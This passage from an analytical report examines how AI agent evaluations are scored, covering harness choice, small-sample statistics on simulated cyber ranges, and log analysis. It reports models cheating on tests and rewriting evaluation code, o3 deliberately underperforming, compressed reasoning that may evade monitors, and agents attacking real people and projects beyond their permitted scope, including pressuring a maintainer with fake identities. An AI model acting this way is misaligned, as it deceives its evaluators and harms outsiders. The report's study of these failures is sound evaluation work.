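The other side wants evaluators to use the strongest credible harness for each system, so that they don't miss capabilities. Zhang and colleagues cite a software benchmark on which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A shared harness doesn't always lower scores this much, though. When METR tried Claude Code and Codex, neither was significantly better than METR's own harnesses.

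OpenAI asks evaluators to run its own models in Codex at least as a baseline, arguing that users are likely to rely on the same interface. OpenAI benefits if its models score well and if more people adopt Codex, although a high score on a dangerous capability can also bring tighter restrictions. The request is reasonable as a minimum for OpenAI's own models, because evaluators can still use a stronger harness.

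OpenAI's suggestion of also using Codex as the shared harness for comparing coding agents is harder to accept. OpenAI writes that it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and compaction, as they do in Codex. Models that other companies trained for different harnesses might therefore be at a disadvantage, but the results would still look like a fair comparison.

Zhang and colleagues propose that nobody should compare models on long tasks without disclosing the harness. Evaluators would either use one specified harness for every model or deliberately vary the harness, testing at least two models in two harnesses. They would describe the setup in a structured "Harness Card".

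They reject the idea that better models will make this unnecessary, because developers have kept redesigning harnesses as models improved. They accept that customers use a model and harness together, but reply that anyone ranking models still has to separate the two.

Disclosure takes little effort, and it is hard to see a good argument against it. However, readers still can't tell from it what the score would have been in another harness. A company can also choose the harness in which its model scores best and disclose it in full. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this.

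### Does reporting both solve the problem?

ARC Prize has decided to report both kinds of result, and the notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* define the two harnesses. We can test this compromise on the GAIA data by treating ReAct as the shared harness and each model's best score as its optimized result. In the shared harness, the top three are GPT-5.5, Gemini and Opus, in that order, with 21 points between first and third. With each model's best harness, the order is Gemini, Opus and GPT-5.5, and the gap is only 4 points. Sonnet and Haiku are fourth and fifth both times.

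A reader needs both sets of scores to see that the order of the bottom two is fairly secure and that the order of the top three depends on the harness. The optimized scores are probably a little too high, because the best of three results on the same questions partly reflects luck.

Even when a report gives both scores, readers can misread the optimized ones. Each provider manages context differently, so two optimized scores compare systems rather than models alone. The Astra coverage also shows that people will repeat the higher number without its label. Two harnesses are also a small sample, as the wide intervals on Online-Mind2Web show.

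Cost is a more practical objection, since a second harness can double the number of runs. An evaluator could pay for some of the extra runs by using fewer tasks. Hardy and colleagues put the full cost of their nine benchmarks at more than $47,000. They project that about 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would still rank models with a reliability of about 0.71, because spreading tasks across benchmarks helps more than adding tasks to one of them. Starace argues that one alternative harness is enough to show whether a score is fragile, but the sample has to be large enough to detect the difference. With 50 tasks and one run each, Vats and Golev couldn't distinguish an 18-point effect from no effect.

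## What have tests of long attack chains found, and how certain are the results?

Multi-step attacks are tested on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Long attack chains are expensive to run, so the best-known results come from about ten runs per model. AISI has published results from three ranges, and researchers at Fudan University in China have released eight more ranges that anyone can use.

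### Two weakly defended networks

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as having about 20 machines in four sections. Experts placed weaknesses in the network and arranged them into a 32-step route, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, an average of 38 minutes per step.

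A step here is a stage of the planned attack route and may take many tool calls. Each step can serve as a milestone, a defined intermediate point that earns partial credit, although AISI calls only the most significant steps milestones.

The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the work of getting in. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the network also has no one watching it and no defensive software, and that the agent faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Each run has a budget of 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap on AISI's narrow tasks.

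The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives its length as seven steps. Cooling Tower has still been harder for AI models than the 32-step range, so step counts alone can't be used to compare difficulty between ranges.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model, and it completed both ranges. The intervals below are calculated from AISI's counts.

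| Model | The Last Ones, completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate | Average steps | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 16 | Not reported |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | 22 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | Not reported | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | Not reported | 3 of 10 |
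| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% | Not reported | Not reported |

GPT-5.5 appears twice because AISI has given two figures for it. AISI first reported 2 completed runs out of 10, the figure in both Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's later post, which also announced the new Mythos results, gives 3 out of 10 and doesn't explain the change. One extra success makes little difference to the estimate, but anyone combining the results needs to know why the figure changed. AISI may have rescored one of the original runs, which would leave the total at ten. It may instead have run a separate batch, in which case GPT-5.5 completed 5 of 20 runs and the interval narrows to 9–49%.

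### What ten runs can establish

The intervals in the table are exact binomial intervals. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

The interval for the later Mythos checkpoint, 26% to 88%, overlaps widely with the first one's, 7% to 65%, so these data alone don't show that the two checkpoints differ. Overlap is only a rough test, since two intervals can overlap slightly when the difference is real, but a direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. If the checkpoints were equally good and completed nine of 20 runs between them, a split at least as uneven as six and three would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

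Only the later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower, which makes a real improvement more likely. But if the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, a split of zero and three successes would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to distinguish reliably between true success rates of 30% and 60%. It estimates that a full 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At that price, all 80 runs would cost about $6,800, although Mythos may cost more per token.

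One genuine completion is enough to show that a system can complete a range, so Mythos's three successes show that it can complete this one in this setup. Opus 4.6's ten failures are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

The intervals cover only the variation between repeated attempts on one network. Even a thousand runs on The Last Ones wouldn't show how well the model attacks a network with different machines and weaknesses. AISI treats comparisons based on its ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its narrow tasks, because it has far fewer ranges.

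### Average steps, furthest step and completion

AISI reports how far agents get as well as how many runs they complete, which helps when most runs fail. But very different results can produce the same average number of steps. An agent that always stops after step 16 averages 16 steps, as does a more dangerous agent that completes all 32 steps in half its runs and none in the rest.

In Mythos's first results, most of its six-step lead over Opus 4.6 comes from three of its ten runs. Mythos averaged 22 steps per run, or about 220 in total, and its three completed runs account for 96 of those. The other seven averaged about 18, not far above the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged over all its runs. This comparison is a little unfair to Mythos, because it drops that model's three best runs and none of Opus's. Still, a reader who saw only the averages might think Mythos reliably gets six steps further,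 when the typical failed run improved much less than that.

The furthest step reached in any run is a useful lower bound on what a system can do, and it matters when an attacker can keep trying. However, it rises with the number of attempts. A model that completes a range 10% of the time has a 41% chance of completing it at least once in five runs and a 65% chance in ten. AISI ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos ten times with the full budget but some older models, including Opus 4.5, only five times, so comparing best runs would favor the newer models even if they were no more capable.

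Both measures also count all steps equally, although some are much harder than others. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 used slightly fewer tokens to reach step 7 than any other model AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. As AISI points out, progress curves don't show whether a stalled model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Starting GLM-5.2 from a saved state just before the step where it stalled, with an empty record, would help show which it lacked.

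End-to-end success comes closest to measuring what people care about, which is whether the agent can take over the network, but it doesn't show the progress that weaker models make. Reporting the number of steps completed in every run would let readers calculate all three measures and see any pattern the average hides.

### When an early step blocks the rest

Cooling Tower has an ordinary office network as well as systems that control machinery, as industrial companies usually do. The first Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the office network, and the run ended before it had a chance to attack the industrial systems. AISI therefore warns against taking its failure as evidence that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

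Suppose an agent gets through the office part 5% of the time and would complete the industrial part 90% of the time when it reached it. It would finish the range in 4.5% of runs. A second agent with the same office success rate but a 0% industrial success rate would never finish. Ten failed runs can't reliably distinguish the two agents, since the first would fail all ten 63% of the time.

The later checkpoint's three completions don't show that it learned to attack industrial systems, because the earlier checkpoint may already have had that ability and lacked only a way through the office network. Starting the earlier checkpoint at the industrial part would test this.

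### An open test on eight networks

Outsiders can't rerun The Last Ones, so an independent test is valuable. For *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated company networks and published them along with the software that runs the agents and checks the results. Of the networks' 156 machines, 43 belong to an attack route and 113 are decoys. Unlike in The Last Ones, the agent receives only the address of an entry point and must first take over the machine there.

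Each attempt ends after 500 agent actions or two hours, whichever comes first. The score is the share of target machines taken over, which the software confirms by looking for evidence on each machine. These are the results without hints:

| Model and harness | Average of three runs | Taken over in at least one of three runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 43.9% | 85 minutes |
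| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15.0% | 22.0% | 92 minutes |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 13.0% | 19.5% | 90 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 12.2% | 19.5% | 81 minutes |
| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 11.4% | 19.5% | 111 minutes |
| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 5.7% | 12.2% | 104 minutes |

GPT-5.5's 31.7% and its 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones measure different things, although the numbers are close. AISI counts runs in which the agent took over the whole network, whereas Liu and colleagues give partial credit for each machine. The best agents took over nearly everything on some of the eight networks and got no further than the entry point on others.

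The results varied a lot between runs. On a single attempt, Qwen scored 19.5%, GLM-5.1 17.1%, and Claude Opus 4.7 12.2%, but Opus was ahead of both when scores were averaged over three attempts. Its score leaves out 12 runs that ended when it refused on safety grounds. Liu and colleagues also describe two attempts by GPT-5.5 on the same machine. In one, it relied on a ready-made tool and failed, and in the other it wrote its own program and succeeded.

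A separate part of the benchmark tests whether agents can find and exploit 110 flaws in 15 web applications. GPT-5.5 found 31 of them in at least one of three runs, but only 17 in two or more. Flaws that took more interactions to reach were harder to find. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of flaws two interactions from the start page and 11% of those six away, an average drop of about a quarter with each further interaction. The deeper flaws may also have been harder in other ways, but the agents did much better when the researchers told them which pages to look at, so reaching the flaw was a large part of the difficulty.

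On the networks, the agents wasted much of their effort on machines with no useful weakness. They also failed to chain one success to the next. On one route, they took over a company wiki containing information they needed to reach another system, but they didn't search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed on the same route.

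Giving the agents concrete hints about the weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.7% to 46.3%. A map of the network alone helped several agents little, because they still had to work out how to get from one machine to the next.

All of these scores probably underestimate what the models can do. GLM-5.1's average run lasted 111 minutes, so many of its runs must have ended at or near the two-hour limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that bigger budgets and better tools could raise the scores, and that their checks may miss valid routes that nobody planned.

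### A network with stronger defenses

Some of the eight networks have antivirus software, fake systems that catch intruders, or a simulated defender. Agents sometimes got past the antivirus software, but they repeatedly set off the fake systems and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that current agents can adapt to defenses but are not yet stealthy.

AISI built Zero Energy, a range designed to resist attack, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the goal was to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that this network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

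Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault interrupted the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, though AISI thinks it might with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% interval of 74% to 100%. Eleven in 11 give 72% to 100%, and the lower bound falls to 62% if the interrupted run counts as a failure. A few runs are enough to show a difference this large. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had only three attempts, chance would produce three failures against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes less than 1% of the time. However, the success counts don't show how close Sol came, and a range without a planned route has no fixed list of steps for giving partial credit.

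According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429 per success. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so both models would have scored zero under a two-hour limit like the one in AgentCyberRange.

An error in the setup of the network's router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but they effectively began inside the network. Their perfect record therefore doesn't show whether they could have completed the step they were able to skip. In Cooling Tower, by contrast, a blocked early step kept the test from showing whether models could complete the later ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve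 hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will strengthen the separation between the parts of the network and test attacks that start from outside as well as inside.

AISI ran all of these tests without internet access, unlike the earlier range tests that OpenAI lists among its testing incidents.

### From a simulated network to a real one

AISI concluded from Mythos's first completions of The Last Ones that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone has given it access. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but it doesn't cover breaking in from outside, operating against a well-defended network, or how often the model would succeed on a different weak network.

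Zero Energy supports a stronger claim about defenses. In every completed run, the two Astra models got past strong security controls without a planted route. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system to respond to an intrusion. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give a team that was monitoring the range plenty of time to notice. The agents also had little reason to avoid detection, so the test can't show whether they could, or how much it would slow them down.

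The simulated company also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old systems that accumulate in a real organization. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. Some of these differences made the network easier to attack than a real one, but the lack of old systems and careless users probably made it harder. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, and that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

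*OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better harness, a bigger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve them. However, AISI tested the models with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so ordinary users of the public versions would face obstacles that the agents did not.

The range also took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Success rates are now so close to 100% that Zero Energy can no longer show which of the two Astra models is more capable, except by time and cost. Harder tests exist, such as Irregular's FrontierCyber, which sets security goals on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws or planned route. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the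 medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

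## Which successes and failures should count?

An evaluator can count GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy as a failure or leave it out. This decision hardly affects the score if only one run is doubtful, but if many are, it can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

Suppose a shop runs its refund agent 100 times, and the grader records 60 successes. The logs show that in 15 of these, the agent copied the amount from an answer file that someone had left on the system. Of the 40 failures, 10 were refusals, and 5 happened because the order was missing from the database.

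| What the evaluator does | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Accepts the grader's results | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Counts the copied answers as failures | 45 of 100 (45%) |
| Discards the copied answers | 45 of 85 (53%) |
| Discards the copied answers, the refusals and the missing orders | 45 of 70 (64%) |

The 45% figure is a cautious estimate of how often the agent can issue a refund by the intended means, since it might have completed some of the 15 runs with copied answers without copying. The 64% figure estimates how often the agent succeeds when it attempts the intended means and the task works, but only if the discarded runs were no harder than the rest. That is often doubtful, because agents may be more likely to take shortcuts on hard tasks. Calculating any rate other than the 60% requires reading the logs.

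### Shortcuts to the score

A shortcut raises the score because the agent gets the graded result without completing the chain. Kirgis and colleagues list agents that found a later, corrected version of the code in a project's history and others that reproduced a study's figures by reading text files instead of running the analysis. Some agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they did.

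Missing steps often reveal a shortcut. If a refund agent enters the right amount without looking up the policy, it must have got the number some other way. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used a language model to read the logs of cybersecurity tests and flag any action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model tested tried to cheat, although no prompt asked it to. According to The Decoder, which took the rates from AISI's charts, GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 18%, so the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

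These rates include only detected attempts. The monitor misses some cases, so the true rates may be higher, but most attempts may not have changed a score. AISI also reviews logs by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge cheating has not inflated any of its reported results.

The log of a model's tool calls is better evidence of whether it cheated than the model's own explanation. When asked afterwards, models in AISI's tests described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that broke the rules. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

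### Three time horizons for one model

Counting shortcuts as successes can greatly change a headline result. METR calculates its time horizons at a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80%. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4's time horizon was 5.7 hours under METR's standard rules and 13 hours if its exploits of the test code counted. The article is labeled as AI-generated and describes the results as preliminary.

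The gap was far wider for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
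|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes gives an estimate beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable, and credits the model with work it didn't do.

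Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures is the most defensible choice for a claim about what the model can do within the rules, because the other two treatments can credit it with ability it hasn't shown. This choice may still understate the model's ability, since the model could perhaps have solved some of these tasks without cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

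METR concluded from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The time-horizon test therefore contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

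A different scoring rule can't recover the missing information. METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. Clearer instructions might help too, since METR thinks the harness's prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

### Answers from the internet or from training

An agent can also raise its score by finding the answer instead of working it out. Kirgis and colleagues cite security agents that found solutions to challenges in online blogs, and web-browsing agents that visited the site hosting the benchmark's data. This is fairly clear from the log, which contains the search and the page it returned. An evaluator can look for the first place the answer appears. If it appears on a web page before the agent has broken into anything, the attack chain didn't produce it.

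A test of what an attacker could achieve might reasonably let an agent read about known weaknesses, because real attackers do. Finding a blog post that contains the exact text the grader expects is different, since nobody has published the equivalent for a real target.

Answers remembered from training are harder to detect because the model needs no tool call to get them. At best, the log contains a correct value that no earlier result could have supplied. Evaluators can reduce this problem by changing details for each run, such as the order number in a shop's test database, so that the agent has to look them up. But a model may still remember the method, for example from a published solution to the same challenge, and a log can't reliably distinguish memory from reasoning. To address this, evaluators need tasks written after the model's training data ends.

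### Broken tasks

Faulty tasks and graders usually lower the score. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Overly strict numerical ranges on CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which explains part of the later rise in its score from 42% to 95%.

The effect is greater when a score requires an agent to succeed on every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded in all five attempts at a τ-bench airline task, and found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate the leading agents' performance by nearly 50%. If a grader wrongly rejected 10% of correct runs at random, even a perfect agent would pass all five attempts only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

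A fault can also help the agent. The router error on Zero Energy, for example, let the models skip the first stage of the attack.

A broken task often shows up in the logs as the same error in run after run. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks on which tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks. But a tool error in a failed run may not have caused the failure, since agents often recover from such errors. Evaluators should check how often the same error occurs in successful runs.

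Broken tasks can also lead agents to break the rules. AISI once accidentally gave a model a cybersecurity task that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. Such a run would score an ordinary zero, which would not show that the task was faulty or that the model had done something its evaluators needed to know about.

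### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A refusal lowers the score without showing that the model lacks the ability. Suppose an agent succeeds in 120 of 400 runs, refuses 80 and fails the rest. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures, but would be 50% if it could have completed every task it refused. Leaving out the refusals gives 37.5%, which assumes that the agent would have done as well on the tasks it refused as on the others. For a claim about capability, the range from 30% to 50% reflects the uncertainty better than any single number. Refusals should stay in the result when the claim is about a product with its safeguards in place.

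Models can also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 reasoning that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and so should answer some incorrectly. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so the final result was the same as if it had never considered it.

Readers of the log can detect sandbagging in these cases because the model wrote down its intention. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra's reasoning is shorter and more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's, which leaves monitors less to read. OpenAI acknowledges that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though its evidence comes largely from tests in which it told them to. So reasoning that shows no sign of sandbagging is weak evidence that a model did its best. Further elicitation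 can provide better evidence. In the auditing game, for example, fine-tuning on one successful run revealed the model's hidden ability.

### Log analysis in seven steps

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a credible evaluation of an agent requires analyzing its logs. They use the logs to check whether a score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, and whether the agent took harmful actions on the way to a correct result.

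Proponents of log analysis answer three objections. They argue that better benchmarks would not be enough, because designers can't anticipate every exploit and more capable agents will find new ones. They also argue that outcomes are not all that matters, because two runs with the same outcome can differ greatly in safety. They accept that log analysis has errors of its own, but reply that it provides information that outcomes can't, at a much lower cost than running more tests. The last reply is the least complete, because how much error is acceptable depends on the purpose. An evaluator looking for dangerous actions can tolerate false alarms and check each one by hand, but correcting a success rate requires both missed cases and false alarms to be rare.

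Dubois and colleagues set out a seven-step procedure and illustrate it with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security challenges. They ran each challenge ten times in a ReAct harness, with a command line, Python and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The scores were unexpectedly low.

| Step | What Dubois and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | Set out to find anything that could make the results inaccurate or invalid |
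| 2. Prepare a database of logs | Collected 1,247 complete logs from four models and several security evaluations |
| 3. Explore the logs | Read low-scoring runs and found agents calling steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway |
| 4. Refine the question | Narrowed it to whether refusals had caused the failures |
| 5. Develop a scanner | Had a language model classify the refusal behavior in each log |
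| 6. Validate the scanner | Compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 logs |
| 7. Use the results | Counted the refusals for each model |

Dubois and colleagues first used a scanner that searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but it missed refusals that used other words. They replaced it with a language model that sorted each log by whether the agent tried in earnest, refused at first but then made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or refused throughout. Early versions sometimes started solving the challenge instead of grading the log, so the researchers made the instructions more explicit.

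The scanner agreed with the researcher on 99.0% of the 400 labels, or all but about 4. On the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, it had an F1 score of 0.998, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. These results call for caution because only one person labeled the logs, and the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner but attributes the result to Claude Sonnet 4. Dubois and colleagues also revised a category after looking at the validation results, then checked the scanner against the same set. Fresh logs would have been a better test, for the same reason that evaluators need held-out tasks.

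The revised category counts an agent as refusing if it abandons a challenge and claims that the challenge is unsolvable. That agent may be avoiding the work, or it may have reached the limit of its ability. On AISI's impossible task, its claim would have been correct. Even if the scanner identifies all such runs accurately, it may not show why the agent stopped. A researcher could rerun the affected challenges with a different prompt, or check that someone can solve them in the same environment. Dubois and colleagues suggest rerunning the refused samples but report only the refusal counts, so the size of the effect on the Cybench score is unknown.

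### A failed run can still show a capability

When an agent takes an unintended route, a single score can only reward it or ignore it, so it is better to record two results, one for the task and one for what the agent did instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits of METR's test software show that it can find and use flaws in a testing system, but they don't show that it can complete long software tasks.

AISI's *Incident Report* provides the clearest case. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organizations.

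| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and worked with the company to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

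An unsanctioned attack of this kind counts as a failure on the intended task. As a separate result, it is evidence that the system can plan and sustain a long attack involving real people and services, but not that it can complete one, because the most serious attempts failed.

Problems occurred in 8% of the runs. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16%, but that counts some runs more than once, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. An ordinary confidence interval would therefore be misleading, and the later runs no longer tested only what each agent could do by itself. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that did this in a third of its runs would still have about a 3%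 chance of not doing it in any of nine runs.

AISI can't yet say how likely this behavior is elsewhere. A fault in some prompts led agents to believe that no solution existed within the permitted scope. The fault doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents in other runs acted the same way with the instructions they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not say how the agents could use the internet.

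It is also uncertain whether the agents knew their targets were real, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. If Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation, its actions are weaker evidence of what it would knowingly do to real people, but equally strong evidence of what it can do.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated attacks

AISI later ran simulations to test for similar behavior in the form of supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by compromising software it relies on. AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra with its cyber classifiers off completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Futurum Group writes that Astra still went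 out of scope in a minority of cases when the task stated the scope explicitly.

OpenAI, however, found that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did across its alignment evaluations as a whole. Both findings can be true, because AISI's finding covers only one kind of attack. Suppose attack simulations make up 10% of a set of tests, and the models break the rules in them at the rates TNW reports. If GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 10% of the other tests and Astra in 4%, Astra would be safer on average, with an overall rate of 6.5% compared with Sol's 9.6%, despite being much more dangerous in the attack simulations.

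The 29.2% also combines willingness with ability, because an agent has to start an attack and then complete it. Astra's success rate on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios was about 2.2 times Sol's. If Astra was also 2.2 times as likely to finish an attack it had started, it would still have to start attacks about twice as often to explain the whole difference. Separate rates for attempted and completed attacks would test this. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that seeing no failures in one setting doesn't establish that a model is reliable in others, and this applies to any such rate.

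### Safer tests and weaker attackers

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) reports that AISI has since resumed most testing, with tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs its evaluations. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access.

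eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to work without internet access by default when testing pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Evaluators must also check before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated.

Cutting off the internet improves a test by stopping agents from looking up the answers. But AISI had allowed access to give agents the tools a real attacker has, including software they could download as needed. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes the same conflict between realism and the risk to outsiders. AISI hopes that fine-grained controls will preserve most of the realism. For instance, an evaluator could install common tools in advance or provide a local copy of a software library, but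 it would have to guess what the agent might need.

The lack of internet access matters more for interpreting failures than successes. The two Astra models took over Zero Energy without it, so the restriction doesn't weaken the claim that they can do it. A model that fails under the same restriction may only have lacked a tool that any attacker could download in a minute.

Live monitoring can change the result too. A monitor that only raises an alert doesn't interrupt the chain, but the alert may come too late. According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI aims to alert its safety teams to concerning behavior within 30 minutes, which is more than a third of the 85 minutes GPT-5.5 averaged per attempt on AgentCyberRange. A monitor that blocks actions is faster, but it will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. If it wrongly blocked one call in 1,000 and each block ended the run, it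 would stop 39% of 500-call runs. Counting those runs as failures would make the model look much less capable than it is, so evaluators need to record blocked runs separately and check the log to see whether the agent had gone out of scope.

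## What should happen when a chain found in testing works on a real system?

Isolating a test keeps an agent away from outsiders' computers, but the agent may still find a flaw that those computers share. If it breaks into an isolated copy of widely used database software, everyone who runs the same version is vulnerable to the same attack. The evaluator then has evidence of what the model can do, but has also found a security flaw that somebody must fix.

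Suppose testers find that the shop's order tool reveals other customers' order numbers, and that its refund tool will refund any order to any card. An agent that chains the two can steal refunds. The shop's owner can use this security finding to see what to repair, and evaluators can use it to guide further elicitation. Evaluators learn that the model can steal refunds, which tools it needed, and what to test next, such as whether it can do the same in a shop with different tools.

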